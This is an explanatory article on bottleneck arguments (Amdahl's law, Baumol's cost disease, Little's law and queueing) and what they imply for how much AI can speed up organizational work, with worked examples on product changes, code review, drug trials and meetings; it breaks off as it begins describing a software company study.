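# Bottleneck arguments from Amdahl and Baumol applied to organizations that use AI

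## What do Amdahl's law and Baumol's cost disease say, and how do they differ?

A bottleneck argument claims that speeding up part of a process does little for the whole, because the parts that stay slow limit it. People often use two such arguments to predict what will happen in companies, laboratories and public offices where artificial intelligence (AI) does some tasks many times faster than humans did. Amdahl's law comes from the engineer Gene Amdahl's 1967 argument about how much faster a computer with many processors could run. Baumol's cost disease, from the same year, is the economist William Baumol's explanation of why schooling, theater and city government keep getting more expensive while manufactured goods do not. *When AI builds itself*, an essay from the AI developer Anthropic, applies Amdahl's law to organizations in general and reports that as AI wrote more of the company's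 code, human review of that code became a new bottleneck.

Suppose a manufacturer takes 60 working days to change a product: 15 for analysis and drafting, 25 for meetings and sign-offs, and 20 for physical testing. An AI system then makes analysis and drafting ten times faster, which cuts that step to 1.5 days and the whole change to 46.5 days. Speedup is old time divided by new time, so the whole change has a speedup of only 60/46.5, or 1.29. A better AI system would hardly help, because even with instant analysis and drafting the change would take 45 days, a speedup of 1.33.

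### Amdahl's law

Amdahl's law is the general form of that sum. Let p be the share of the original time that goes to the part that gets faster, and let s be the speedup of that part. Then:

speedup of the whole = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

If the original total time is 1, the untouched part still takes 1 − p, and the improved part, which used to take p, now takes p/s. The new total is (1 − p) + p/s, and dividing the old total by the new one gives the formula. For the product change, p is 15/60, or 0.25, and s is 10, so the speedup is 1/(0.75 + 0.025), which is 1.29 again.

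As s grows without limit, p/s approaches zero and the speedup approaches its maximum, 1/(1 − p). *Retrospective on Amdahl's Law in the Multicore Era* (Hill and Marty, 2017) gives the example of a program that spends 75 percent of its time in one function. Even if that function became infinitely fast, the program would run at most four times as fast.

| Share of time that gets faster (p) | Speedup of the whole if that part is 10 times faster | Ceiling if that part is instant |
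| --- | --- | --- |
| 25% | 1.29 | 1.33 |
| 50% | 1.82 | 2 |
| 75% | 3.08 | 4 |
| 90% | 5.26 | 10 |
| 99% | 9.17 | 100 |

Making drafting ten times faster achieves nearly all of the possible gain in the top row, but less than half of it in the bottom row. The value of a more capable AI system to an organization therefore depends heavily on p, and much less on how well the system performs its own task.

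In 1967, computer designers disagreed about how to build faster machines. Some wanted to connect many processors and have them work on a problem together, while Amdahl, then at IBM, defended the single fast processor. Amdahl (1967) observed that for about ten years, some 40 percent of the instructions executed in production runs had gone to "housekeeping", the management of data, which seemed to have to happen in sequence. He thought a special-purpose machine might halve that share but was unlikely to cut it to a third of its size. Housekeeping alone would then limit a parallel machine to between five and seven times the sequential rate. (A sequential share of 20 percent gives a ceiling of 1/0.2, or 5; a third of 40 percent gives 7.5.) He concluded that effort spent on parallel speed was wasted without gains in sequential speed "of very nearly the same magnitude".

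Amdahl's published paper has no equations. According to HPCwire's *Gene Amdahl a Personal Tribute* (2015), Amdahl showed the formula on slides in a debate with Daniel Slotnick, where he argued that the ILLIAC IV, a parallel machine, would get only a two- to fourfold speedup from 64 processors. Willis Ware reproduced the formula in a RAND report three years later and called it "Amdahl's law". Amdahl never meant the argument to cover machines whose processors have their own memories and run their own instructions, and he later supported such machines.

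Programs have since reached much larger speedups than Amdahl foresaw, as HPCwire's *Compilers and More* (2015) points out. The formula still holds because it is arithmetic, but his estimate of how much work had to run in sequence did not hold. Anyone who applies the law to an organization has to make a similar estimate.

Recent writers on AI have applied Amdahl's law to engineering work. Wang (2026), in *Between Spark and Silicon*, considers a hardware design project in which engineers spend 20 percent of the time producing candidate designs. An AI system that does this 20 times faster speeds up the project by a factor of 1.235. The ceiling is 1.25, which the project would reach if producing designs took no time. Wang's 20 percent is an illustrative figure, not a measurement. A column from the technology publisher O'Reilly also puts writing code at about 20 percent of a software developer's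 job and concludes that perfect, instant code would bring "only" a 20 percent speedup. The time would actually fall by 20 percent, which is a speedup factor of 1.25. This error is small here but grows with the share of time saved, since cutting 90 percent of the time is a tenfold speedup.

The same column raises a harder problem of where to draw the boundary of "the whole". A software team belongs to a company that also has to market and sell the product. If the developers' work makes up half of the time it takes to get a feature to customers, coding is 10 percent of that longer process, and the ceiling drops from 1.25 to 1.11. Two people who agree on every fact about the AI system can still disagree about its value if one is thinking of the team and the other of the company.

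The formula can also apply to quantities other than elapsed time. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) uses it for human effort in AI-assisted work. AI agents correspond to the processors, routine subtasks to the work that can run in parallel, and the novel part of a task, which a person has to think through, to 1 − p. Although the algebra is identical, a limit on how much human effort AI saves differs from a limit on how soon the work is done.

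### Baumol's cost disease

Baumol's model depends on wages and prices, which Amdahl's formula leaves out. Baumol (1967), in *Macroeconomics of Unbalanced Growth*, divided the economy into two sectors. In the progressive sector, output per hour of work rises steadily through innovation, investment and large-scale production. Manufacturing is the obvious example, because the buyer of an air conditioner doesn't know or care how much labor went into it, so the maker can use less. In the stagnant sector (Baumol wrote "nonprogressive"), output per hour rises only occasionally, because the labor is what the customer is paying for. For example, a half-hour horn quintet takes two and a half person-hours to perform, and parents become alarmed when a teacher's class grows to 50. Baumol treated the difference between the sectors as a matter of degree, since a jet gets a visiting lecturer across the country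 faster, but he thought it came from the technology of each activity rather than from accidents of its history.

The costs rise because wages rise. Workers can move between sectors, at least in the long run, so pay in the two sectors goes up together. Suppose that wages and factory productivity both rise by 2 percent a year. The factory pays 2 percent more for an hour of work and gets 2 percent more out of it, so an air conditioner costs as much to make as before. The quintet pays 2 percent more for the same half hour of music, so its cost per concert goes up by 2 percent every year, without limit. If wages stayed flat instead, the concert would cost the same and the air conditioner would become cheaper. The ratio between the two costs changes in the same way in either case, and the argument depends on that ratio.

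Baumol argued that if buyers keep spending the same fraction of their money on each sector, they get less and less of the stagnant sector's product relative to the other, and it may almost disappear. He gave large stately houses and handmade pottery as examples. If buyers instead keep the quantities of the two products in the same proportion, as families did with higher education, labor has to move to the stagnant sector, because the progressive sector needs fewer people each year to make its share of the output.

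Keeping the proportions also slows growth. Let r be the growth rate of productivity in the progressive sector, t the time in years, and K the ratio of stagnant to progressive labor at the start. With a constant labor force, Baumol's model gives:

growth rate of total output = r / (1 + K·e^(rt))

Here e^(rt) is the factor by which progressive productivity has grown so far. If r is 2 percent and the labor force starts evenly split, so that K is 1, total output initially grows at 1 percent a year. After 35 years the stagnant sector employs two-thirds of all workers and growth is down to 0.66 percent. After a century it employs 88 percent and growth is 0.24 percent. Productivity in the progressive sector is still growing at 2 percent a year, but that growth applies to a shrinking share of the work. Total growth sinks towards zero because Baumol set productivity growth in the stagnant sector at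 zero. If that sector improved at half a percent a year, total growth would sink towards half a percent.

The shift in shares can also happen within a single organization, and in far less than a century. If two tasks take 50 hours each and one becomes ten times faster, it takes 5 hours. The other task still takes 50 hours, but its share of the total rises from half to 91 percent. In the product change, making drafting ten times faster raises the share of time spent on sign-offs, meetings and tests from 75 percent to 97 percent. A second tenfold improvement in drafting would save 1.35 days, less than the firm could save by cutting two days of meetings.

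In *Information Technology and the Service Sector*, Baumol (1985) gives an example from computing. During the 1970s, hardware became drastically cheaper, while people still wrote software more or less by hand. By some estimates, the share of computing budgets spent on software and other manual work rose from about 20 percent to about 80 percent over the decade. If spending on that work had stayed level, hardware spending would have had to fall sixteen-fold to produce this shift.

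### Time against cost

Amdahl's law gives exactly Baumol's growth rate when the fast part of a job improves continuously. If s in Amdahl's formula equals e^(rt), the speedup of the whole job grows at the rate r/(1 + K·e^(rt)), where K equals (1 − p)/p. A project that needs every step once and an economy that keeps its outputs in fixed proportions therefore run into the same limit, which probably explains why people so often cite Amdahl and Baumol together.

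The two arguments still address different questions. Amdahl's law concerns elapsed time over a fixed list of steps. The sign-offs in the example take 25 days both before and after the AI system arrives, though their share of the total rises. Baumol's argument concerns costs and shares over time. The stagnant activity becomes more expensive, even though the activity itself has not changed, because the people who do it could earn more elsewhere. For this reason, an approver's hour might cost a firm more each year while the approval takes as long as it always did. Baumol's model includes no sequence of steps and no waiting, so it cannot be used to predict when a particular project will be finished.

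Baumol also recognized that consumers can give up a good, such as stately houses, when its price rises, a choice that Amdahl's formula rules out. A firm that needs an approval for every product change can't buy part of an approval when approvers are expensive, but it can make fewer changes or alter the rule.

### Cycle time, throughput and cost

Cycle time is the elapsed time from the start of a piece of work to its completion, including waiting. Throughput is the number of pieces of work completed in a given period. In an organization, either can change without the other. They are easy to confuse because, for a single worker who does one thing at a time, a shorter cycle time means higher throughput.

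In a more detailed version of the example, one team drafts the changes one at a time and can finish four drafts in 60 days. Many changes can go through sign-off at the same time. The firm has only one test rig, which holds one product for 20 days, so it can test three products in 60 days. The rig is the bottleneck for throughput, even though sign-off is the longest step in any one project. With AI, the team could write 40 drafts in 60 days, but the firm would still complete only three changes. Each change could take 46.5 days instead of 60 if the firm starts new changes no faster than the rig can take them.

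Now suppose the firm has ten rigs. Before AI, it completed four changes in 60 days, as many as the team could draft. With AI, it completes 30. Throughput is 7.5 times higher, but the speedup of each project is still 1.29. Throughput can also rise without any improvement in cycle time. If ten AI agents each took the full 15 days to write a draft, the firm could run ten changes for every one it ran before, and each would still take 60 days.

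Cost also behaves differently because it depends on hands-on time, the part of cycle time in which someone is working on the item. Most of a 25-day sign-off is waiting. Suppose a change takes 15 person-days of drafting, 3 of meetings and approvals, and 6 of work on the rig. AI cuts the total labor from 24 person-days to 10.5.

| Quantity | Before AI | With AI | Change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cycle time of one change | 60 days | 46.5 days | 1.29 times faster |
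| Throughput, one test rig | 3 per 60 days | 3 per 60 days | none |
| Throughput, ten test rigs | 4 per 60 days | 30 per 60 days | 7.5 times as many |
| Hands-on labor per change | 24 person-days | 10.5 person-days | 2.3 times less |

Every row describes the same AI system. If a manager reports that AI has more than halved the labor in a product change, and a customer sees little difference in how long a change takes, they can both be right.

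*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar pattern at a software company whose technology chief had ordered a doubling of output with AI. Between early 2025 and April 2026, the monthly number of pull requests (proposed code changes) per active developer rose from 21.2 to 44.3, a factor of 2.09. The paper's more cautious estimate of AI's own contribution is a factor of 1.46. Individual changes did not speed up to match. Average review time grew by about 12 percent after a developer adopted AI, and pull requests that the company labeled as AI-authored took longer than others from first commit to merge. That last comparison is only a correlation, since developers may give AI different kinds of work, and the changes also became larger. Spending on the main AI coding tool rose about twenty-fold per developer in the nine months to April 2026,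 and more than tenfold per pull request.

### Order and substitution

Amdahl's formula adds up the steps as if each began when the previous one ended. In real work, steps overlap, and the critical path, the longest chain of steps that must follow one another, sets the shortest possible cycle time. For example, someone cooking a roast that needs two hours in the oven can prepare the vegetables meanwhile. A hotter oven might make dinner ready sooner, but a faster peeler would only save effort, because the vegetables are not on the critical path.

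Wang argues that the simple formula can fail because a faster generator of designs may have no effect on elapsed time if its output was already waiting for a mandatory review or a slot on a tool. Overlapping two steps can also shorten a project even when the total work stays the same. Suppose the manufacturer could run the physical tests during the sign-offs. Without any AI, the change would take 40 days, 15 for drafting and 25 for the sign-offs, since the tests would finish before the sign-offs did. Faster drafting would then cut this to 26.5 days, a speedup of 1.51, compared with 1.29 for the strictly sequential process. The speedup is larger because drafting makes up a larger share of the elapsed time.

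How much the slow steps hold back the rest also depends on whether anything can replace them. Two things are complements when more of one is worth little without more of the other. For example, a hundred left shoes and one right shoe make only one pair. Two things are substitutes when one can do the other's job, as when a commuter takes the bus instead of the train.

Most pairs lie somewhere between, and economists measure where with the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma). It is the percentage change in the ratio of the amounts people use when the ratio of the prices changes by 1 percent. If train fares rise by 10 percent relative to bus fares and a commuter's ratio of train trips to bus trips falls by 20 percent, σ is about 2. If milk becomes 10 percent more expensive relative to coffee and the same commuter puts 2 percent less milk in each cup, σ is about 0.2. When σ is 0, the proportions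 are fixed, as with shoes. When it is below 1, the two things count as complements, and whichever becomes more expensive takes a growing share of the budget. When it is above 1, they count as substitutes, and the one that becomes more expensive takes a shrinking share. When it is exactly 1, the shares don't change.

In these terms, Amdahl's law is a case of σ = 0. Each product change needs a draft, a set of approvals and a round of tests, and more or better drafts can't make up for a missing test. Baumol considered two cases. If the sectors' outputs stay in fixed proportions, σ is again 0 and labor moves into the stagnant sector. If spending shares stay constant, σ is 1 and the stagnant sector's output shrinks instead. Much of the disagreement about AI and bottlenecks is about which of these cases an organization resembles.

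### What the argument assumes

The predicted 1.29 speedup for an organization depends on three assumptions that can each be wrong: the steps stay the same, their order stays the same, and only the drafting changes speed.

The list can change. A firm might decide that minor product changes need only half as many approvals, which would cut the 46.5 days to 34, a speedup of 1.76 over the original 60. People may also take on different work once the tools improve. In *Reevaluating Amdahl's Law* (1988), the computer scientist John Gustafson based his reply to Amdahl on the observation that users given a more powerful machine run larger problems on it. Similarly, a manufacturer that can draft faster might analyze twenty versions of a change where it used to analyze one. The project would take as long as before, but the product might be better, and a speedup calculation would not measure that gain.

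The order of the steps can also change. Running tests alongside sign-offs, combined with the faster drafting, cuts the total from the original 60 days to 26.5, a speedup of 2.26. Most of the improvement comes from the change in schedule.

AI may also speed up the remaining steps. It can summarize a proposal for the people who must approve it, or find a fault in simulation before the product reaches the rig. If sign-offs and tests each went twice as fast, the change would take 24 days, a speedup of 2.5. Wang uses the formula to caution people against extrapolating from one accelerated stage to a whole project, but leaves open that AI could bring broad gains by accelerating the other stages.

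But the remaining steps can also get slower. *Queue & AI* (2026) describes how AI makes drafts easy to produce, human reviewers miss some of the errors in them, and those errors come back later as rework. If the manufacturer's sign-offs took 12 percent longer because there was more to check, the speedup would fall from 1.29 to 1.21. If sign-offs and tests together took 30 percent longer, the delay would cancel the 13.5 days that AI saved on drafting.

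## Which steps of an organization's work resist speeding up, and why?

Applying Amdahl's formula to an organization requires an estimate of p, the share of elapsed time that AI can shorten. AI most obviously shortens hands-on time. An AI system that drafts a contract in one minute doesn't shorten the days the contract then spends in a manager's inbox. The estimate therefore depends on how elapsed time divides into hands-on time and waiting time. It also depends on why the waiting happens, since checking the inbox more often would eliminate some of it but not all.

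### How much of cycle time is work

The best-known estimate comes from the management consultant George Stalk, who wrote in *Time*, a 1988 article for the Harvard Business Review, that products in a traditional factory receive value for only 0.05 to 2.5 percent of the time they spend there. He did not explain how he arrived at that range. People now cite it as a broader rule, that products and services of all kinds receive value for 0.05 to 5 percent of their time in a company's system. Patel's *Time as Leverage* gives this version and links it to *Competing Against Time*, a later book by Stalk and Thomas Hout. This rule of thumb is probably a poor guide to any particular office.

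Value-stream studies give firmer numbers. They follow a piece of work through a process, time each step, and classify the step by whether it adds anything the customer wants. *Product Development Value Stream Mapping (PDVSM) Manual* (McManus, 2005), a guide for US aerospace companies, reports that engineering jobs sat idle 62 percent of the time. According to lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare, that number comes from a detailed study at a member company of the research consortium behind the manual. The engineers themselves were busy. An engineer with ten open jobs can work all day while nine of them are waiting at any moment.

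McManus also calculates that a typical job undergoes value-adding work only 12 percent of the time, a figure he calls "notional". He multiplied the 38 percent of time in which jobs were active by the 31 percent of their effort that engineers rated as adding value. The ratings came from an opinion survey at a workshop. He also cites idle times of 75 to 90 percent from improvement projects, but companies had picked the processes in those projects because they were bottlenecks.

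*Waste in Contract Document Preparation Using Lean Service* (Sihombing, Ernawati and Dewi, 2026) reports how long it took to prepare contracts at a state-owned electricity company in Jakarta. Over five observed cycles, a contract took an average of 4,842 minutes, or about 81 hours. Only 235 minutes, 4.9 percent, counted as value-added. People worked on the contract for longer than that, because the study classifies checking a document as necessary but not value-adding. Inspection took 52 percent of the time and delay 31 percent. Drafting the contract took 330 minutes, while approval by three managers in turn took 2,583.

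Software companies' planning tools record when each work item changes status. In *When Development Capacity Is Not the Constraint* (2026), Kersten summarizes such records from thousands of software processes. Work spent 48 percent of its time in planning and funding, 8 percent in active development, and 44 percent in testing and release. These figures measure how long work stayed in each phase, so the 8 percent may include some waiting and the other 92 percent certainly includes some work. The records come from customers of Planview, which sells process-management software, and were almost two years old when Kersten wrote. Atlassian, another software vendor, says individual work takes up roughly half of the cycle in a small startup and a tenth in a heavily regulated firm, but gives no source.

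| Process | Basis of the figure | Share of elapsed time | Speedup if that share took no time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Traditional factories (Stalk) | No stated method | 0.05–2.5% receiving value | 1.00–1.03 |
| Aerospace engineering (McManus) | Tracked jobs | 38% active | 1.61 |
| Contract documents (Sihombing and colleagues) | Five observed cycles | 4.9% value-added | 1.05 |
| Software (Kersten) | Vendor's records | 8% in development | 1.09 |

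The shares differ partly because the studies counted different things. The aerospace figure is the closest to a measure of hands-on time, and it gives by far the highest ceiling on speedup. Anyone who treats a value-added share as a hands-on share will therefore underestimate what AI could do, because AI can also help with checking and other work that customers never see.

### Why the slow steps are slow

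*The Time Paradigm*, an article from Stalk's consulting firm, BCG, attributes delays to batching, authorization schedules, rework, and handoffs between departments. Sorting slow steps by what would have to change to speed them up is more useful for predicting what AI will do. That could be a natural process, a person's available attention, a rule, or the behavior of someone outside the organization.

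A physical process sets the pace when builders test concrete 28 days after pouring it. AI might predict the 28-day strength from early measurements, or help design a mix that hardens sooner, but it can't make concrete already in the mold cure faster. Physical steps also tend to involve delays that come from how the work is organized. BCG describes an appliance maker whose development teams found they could save months, without changing how the appliances behaved, by moving several performance tests from the company's central laboratories to the design teams.

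Scarce attention also limits how fast an organization can work. If an executive has 20 hours a week for decisions and each takes an hour, they can make only 20 a week, however good the proposals are. Modern Machine Shop's *Stories From The Lean Office* describes a custom fabricator whose 14-week lead time contained one week of value-added work. Much of the rest was spent waiting for approval from managers who were often unavailable. *Peer Code Review in Research Software Development* (2025) reports a survey of people who write research software. Of those surveyed, 84 percent spent no more than five hours a week reviewing code, yet many had to wait four to seven days for a first response to their own code.

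AI can shorten the reading, gather missing facts, and catch incomplete proposals before they reach the executive. If that halves the time per decision, she can make 40 a week. It helps less when she has to check the summary against the original, or when she spent the hour weighing a hard choice rather than reading. AI can also take over a review entirely. *AI-to-AI Code Reviews of GitHub Pull Requests* (2026) found that AI reviewers typically began within one to five minutes of a code change being ready. A change still needs approval after a first review, and an organization that accepts the AI's verdict has handed that decision to the AI. The software company that He and colleagues studied kept pace partly by sending many changes through AI review and automatic approval.

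Some rules fix a minimum time. Large US employers must generally give workers 60 days' notice of a mass layoff, and companies planning a large merger must usually wait 30 days after notifying the authorities. Companies can use AI to prepare the notice sooner, but they must still wait out the period. Whether the period could be shorter depends on what people use it for. Antitrust officials spend the 30 days examining the deal and can end the wait early, so AI that helps them read could shorten it under the present law. Workers spend the 60 days looking for jobs, and faster paperwork at the employer doesn't help them do that. Many other rules require a particular person's approval but set no timing, so the delay depends on that person's attention.

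Suppliers, customers, courts and other outside parties work at their own pace for any of these reasons. A company can send them clearer requests and answer their questions at once. Stalk gives the example of Atlas Door, an American maker of industrial doors that automated its pricing and scheduling in the 1980s. It could quote a price and delivery date for 95 percent of orders while the caller was still on the phone, while buyers elsewhere had waited more than a week. Its customers could then plan sooner, but Atlas could not control when a construction site would be ready for the door. Outside parties can adopt AI too, but a company cannot be sure when they will.

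### Amodei's limiting factors

The most cited attempt to list the limits on what AI can speed up is by Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic. Amodei (2024), in *Machines of Loving Grace*, asked how much a large amount of extra intelligence would help with different tasks, and named five things that hold it back:

- The outside world has its own speed. Cells and animals grow at a fixed rate, hardware and people take time to respond, and many experiments have to follow one another.
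- Some questions need data that do not exist. Particle physicists have plenty of theories but too few accelerator results to choose between them.
- Some systems are too complex or chaotic for even a very capable AI to predict much further ahead than people can.
- Humans impose constraints, including legal requirements on clinical trials, reluctance to change habits, and the behavior of governments.
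- Physical laws set limits that nothing can remove, such as the speed of light.

Amodei expects how much intelligence can add, given limits such as data and social factors, to vary by task. He rejects the idea that intelligence is "magic fairy dust", but finds it equally implausible that these limits would leave better-than-human intelligence with very little to add. His list concerns science and society, so it only partly matches the reasons why work in an organization is slow. It has no separate entry for scarce attention, which causes much of the waiting in offices.

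He also claims that several of these limits loosen with time, though physical laws do not. At first, intelligence depends heavily on the other factors. Later it increasingly provides ways around them, such as a new cell experiment for a question that used to require live animals.

Animal testing shows that this can happen, but slowly. In 2022 Congress removed the requirement to test new drugs on animals before human trials. In April 2025 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) published a plan to make animal studies the exception within three to five years, with computer models and lab-grown tissue among the replacements. Before a regulator can rely on a replacement, someone has to show that it predicts what happens in people, which takes its own experiments and approvals. Amodei is probably right about the direction, but "over time" can mean a decade, and he leaves the pace open.

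### A clinical trial

Drug trials are slow for all four reasons. Suppose a company runs a late-stage trial in which each patient takes a drug for a year. The durations below are invented, except for the FDA's usual target of about a year to decide on a new drug after submission.

| Stage | Without AI | With AI | What sets the remaining time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Protocol, hospital contracts, ethics approval | 8 months | 4 months | Committees and hospitals |
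| Recruitment | 18 months | 12 months | Eligible patients who agree |
| Follow-up of the last patient | 12 months | 12 months | The disease |
| Data cleaning and analysis | 4 months | 1 month | Checks by people |
| Writing the application | 4 months | 1 month | Checks by people |
| Regulator's review | 12 months | 12 months | The regulator |
| Total | 58 months | 42 months | |

AI drafts the protocol, searches medical records for patients who qualify, flags errors in the data as they arrive, and writes most of the application. This makes the trial 1.38 times faster. If every stage except follow-up and review took no time, the trial would still take 24 months, a speedup of 2.42 times.

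However, adding staff can shorten the FDA's review but not the twelve months in which patients take the drug. In June 2025 the FDA announced a voucher program for selected drugs that aims to cut its review from 10–12 months to one or two. The agency can do this with or without AI, by assigning more staff and meeting as a team. A two-month review would bring the total in the example down from 42 months to 32.

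Whether follow-up can shrink depends on what the trial measures. Many trials end once enough patients have had an event, such as a heart attack. If half of the patients get the drug, and the trial is to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a real effect at the usual 5 percent significance level, the number of events it needs is roughly:

events = 31.4 / (ln HR)²

HR, the hazard ratio, is the rate of events among treated patients divided by the rate among the others, and ln is the natural logarithm. A trial of a drug that cuts the rate by 20 percent (an HR of 0.8) needs about 630 events, while a trial of a drug that halves the rate needs about 65. If one patient in ten has an event each year, 630 events take 6,300 patient-years, which could be 3,150 patients for two years or 6,300 patients for one. In this kind of trial, faster recruitment shortens the wait for results, and a better drug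 shortens it much more. Amodei likewise attributes much of the slowness of trials to the need to evaluate drugs that barely work.

The Covid-19 vaccines are his example. Pfizer and BioNTech began a trial in late July 2020, enrolled more than 40,000 volunteers, and by mid-November had 170 cases of the disease, 162 of them in the placebo group. But the FDA also wanted at least half of the participants to have two months of follow-up after their last dose, so that side effects had time to appear. Doubling the number of volunteers would have produced the cases sooner, but it would not have shortened the follow-up.

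Better trial design can also save time. If AI predicts each patient's outcome from earlier records, statisticians can subtract the predictable part of the variation. For a numerical outcome such as lung capacity, a correlation of 0.5 between prediction and result cuts the number of patients needed by 0.5², or 25 percent. In the example, that would shorten recruitment by about three months but would not shorten follow-up.

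A trial can also measure an early sign of benefit instead of the final outcome. This shortens follow-up, but the early sign may not predict the outcome. In the 1980s doctors gave heart-attack survivors drugs that suppressed irregular heartbeats, expecting them to prevent deaths. A trial that counted deaths found that patients on two of the drugs died more often than those on placebo. AI may find better early signs, but to show that one is reliable, researchers need data from patients who were followed until the final outcome.

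AI has so far saved time in discovering drugs rather than in testing them, as the drug rentosertib shows. Insilico Medicine used AI to choose both the biological target and the molecule, for a disease that scars the lungs, and published a mid-stage trial in *Nature Medicine* in 2025. The 71 patients took the drug or a placebo for 12 weeks, as they would have if chemists had found the molecule without AI. Lung capacity rose by 98 milliliters on the highest dose and fell by 20 on placebo, a promising result that still needs larger and longer trials. If AI-designed drugs fail less often, companies will get more approved drugs from the same number of trials, which would lower the cost per drug even if no trial became shorter.

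### What a meeting does

Meetings look like the easiest work for AI to replace, because much of what people say in them could have been a document. They also delay work by more than the hour on the calendar, since everyone has to be free at once. If each person is free in any given working hour with probability q, independently of the others, the average wait for an hour that suits n people is 1/qⁿ hours. With q at one half, three people wait 8 working hours and six people wait 64, or eight working days. Real calendars are less random, and an executive can clear an afternoon, but the wait still grows quickly with each extra person. AI can find the free hour instantly, but it shortens the wait much more if it makes three of the six people unnecessary.

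Whether AI can replace a meeting depends on why people attend. If they attend to give or hear updates, a written summary can serve instead, and AI can now write one cheaply and answer follow-up questions at any hour. Updates probably make up a large part of most meetings. The replacement works only if people read the summary, which takes some of the attention that the meeting took.

Conflict is harder to resolve through a document. A good analysis may settle a disagreement between two departments overnight if they are working from different facts, but if both want the same budget, it just gives each side better arguments. AI could propose compromises or work out what each side would accept, which might shorten the meeting, but someone still has to give something up, or someone with authority over both has to choose.

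People also use meetings to commit to plans. When the head of manufacturing agrees to a launch date in front of the heads of sales and finance, each of them knows that the others heard it and can start hiring or spending based on that date. Circulating a plan doesn't give them that assurance, because nobody can tell who has read it and who will stand by it. A recorded vote or signatures can, often faster than a meeting. Each person must still decide whether to be answerable for the plan, which is slow, and an AI system that drafted the plan can't decide for them.

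### Steps that cannot go faster and steps that nobody has made faster

A value-stream study or a set of software records measures how long a step takes now, not how long it has to take. Amdahl's formula doesn't separate necessary delays from avoidable ones either, since 1 − p includes both a drug's follow-up period and the time an email sits unread. Using today's waiting time as 1 − p therefore gives the maximum speedup only for an organization that changes nothing else.

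One way to tell the two apart is to look for someone who gets the same result sooner. McManus describes a company that rearranged how it released engineering drawings so that each one moved straight from step to step. The company kept every significant engineering and review step but cut the number of signatures by 63 percent. Cycle time fell sharply, and the share of drawings that needed rework fell from 66 percent to under 3 percent. Engineering hours hardly changed, because almost all of the time saved had been spent waiting. In *Your Team Uses AI. Why Aren't You 10x Faster?*, Logic, a six-person software startup, says that its team members often review each other's code within minutes, while large firms often take days. A large firm may not be able to match that because it has more to coordinate, but the comparison suggests that reading the code is not what takes days.

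Applying the same test to the 60-day product change gives a higher maximum speedup than the 1.33 possible from instant drafting alone, because only the 20 days on the test rig are physical. If the three person-days of work in meetings and approvals took three days, with no waiting between them, the change would take 24.5 days with AI drafting, a speedup of 2.45.

Delays that are removable in principle can still last for years. In the late 1970s Toyota could build a car in less than two days, according to Stalk, but its separate sales company needed 15 to 26 days to close the sale, transmit and schedule the order, and deliver the car. The engineers at the manufacturing company were angry about the delay. Toyota merged the two companies in 1982, replaced the sales company's directors, and connected its salespeople to the factory's schedule by computer. By 1987 the whole process took eight days,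 including building the car.

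## What happens to waiting times when AI speeds up only the first steps?

Most of the 25 days that sign-offs take in the product change are spent waiting, and the wait for a busy approver depends on how much other work the approver has. If AI lets staff send more work to the same approver, each sign-off takes longer, and the whole process can end up slower than it was without AI. Amdahl's formula leaves this effect out because it treats the slow steps as fixed, so the sign-offs take 25 days whether the firm drafts four changes or forty.

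### How waiting grows with workload

Little's law, which the operations researcher John Little proved in 1961, connects waiting to the amount of unfinished work:

average number of items in the system = average arrivals per week × average weeks each item spends there

If 8 items a week reach a reviewer and each takes half a week on average to come back, the reviewer has 4 on hand on average. This relationship, called Little's law, holds for any order of work and any pattern of arrivals, as long as items leave as fast as they arrive over the long run. So if the reviewer's pile doubles while the reviewer completes the same number each week, the average item takes twice as long to come back.

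Predicting the size of the pile takes a model of how work arrives. The simplest one, which queueing theorists call M/M/1, gives:

average time in the system = 1 / (capacity − arrivals)

Capacity is the number of items the reviewer could complete in a week if there were always something to review. The time includes both the wait and the review itself. For a reviewer who can handle 10 items a week, the formula gives these averages:

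| Arrivals per week | Share of time the reviewer is busy | Average time per item | Average number of items on hand |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | 50% | 0.2 weeks | 1 |
| 8 | 80% | 0.5 weeks | 4 |
| 9 | 90% | 1 week | 9 |
| 9.5 | 95% | 2 weeks | 19 |
| 12 | 100% | keeps growing | grows by 2 a week |

The formula follows from Little's law. If W is the average time, then an average of arrivals × W items are already there when a new item arrives. The new item waits for all of them and then for its own review, and each review takes 1/capacity weeks. So W = (arrivals × W + 1)/capacity, and solving for W gives the formula.

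Items wait even when the reviewer can handle 10 a week and gets only 8, because they arrive unevenly. A reviewer who has nothing to do on Monday can't save those hours for Thursday, when five items arrive at once. The less spare capacity there is, the longer each bunch takes to clear. With 12 arrivals a week there is no spare capacity, so the backlog grows by two items a week. After ten weeks, 20 items are waiting and a new one takes about two weeks. After a year, the backlog is over 100 items and the wait is over ten weeks.

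Suppose a team takes a week to write each item and sends 8 a week to this reviewer, so an item takes 1.5 weeks in all. AI then makes writing ten times faster. With review fixed at half a week, Amdahl's formula gives a new total of 0.6 weeks, a speedup of 2.5, which is correct if the team keeps sending 8 items a week. If the team uses the time it saved to send 9.5, an item takes 0.1 weeks to write and two weeks to get through review. The total is then 2.1 weeks, 40 percent longer than before AI. A 16 percent rise in arrivals, to about 9.3 a week, is enough to cancel the whole gain in cycle time. Throughput rises from 8 items a week to 9.5, but it can never pass 10.

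Waiting times can grow even if the number of items doesn't. If AI-written items are larger and each review takes 10 percent longer, capacity falls to 9.1 reviews a week, and the average time at 8 arrivals a week rises from half a week to 0.92 weeks. If reviews take as long as before but 15 percent of them lead to another review of the same item, the average time rises to two weeks.

The formula assumes that one reviewer takes items one at a time, that items arrive at random and independently of each other, and that many reviews are short and a few are very long. It also assumes that nobody withdraws an item, that authors send work at the same rate however long the queue gets, and that conditions stay the same long enough for the averages to settle.

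These waiting times depend on the assumptions. If every review took exactly a tenth of a week, an item would take 1.05 weeks at 9.5 arrivals a week instead of two weeks. If AI agents delivered their work in overnight batches, it would take more than two weeks. The full delay also takes time to build up near capacity. At 9.5 arrivals a week, a queue that starts empty is still well short of its long-run average length after a year, so a team may not see the full effect of a new tool until well after that. Real authors do react to a long queue, by chasing the reviewer, going around them or starting something else. The formula is therefore a better guide to how sharply waiting rises near capacity than to how long any particular wait will be.

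### A company that doubled its code output

A study of a software company by He and colleagues comes close to testing this. The company's technology chief gave staff twelve months from June 2025 to double their output. The study covers 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. Because developers adopted AI tools at different times, the study could compare each developer's change in output after adoption with the change over the same months among colleagues whose AI use stayed constant.

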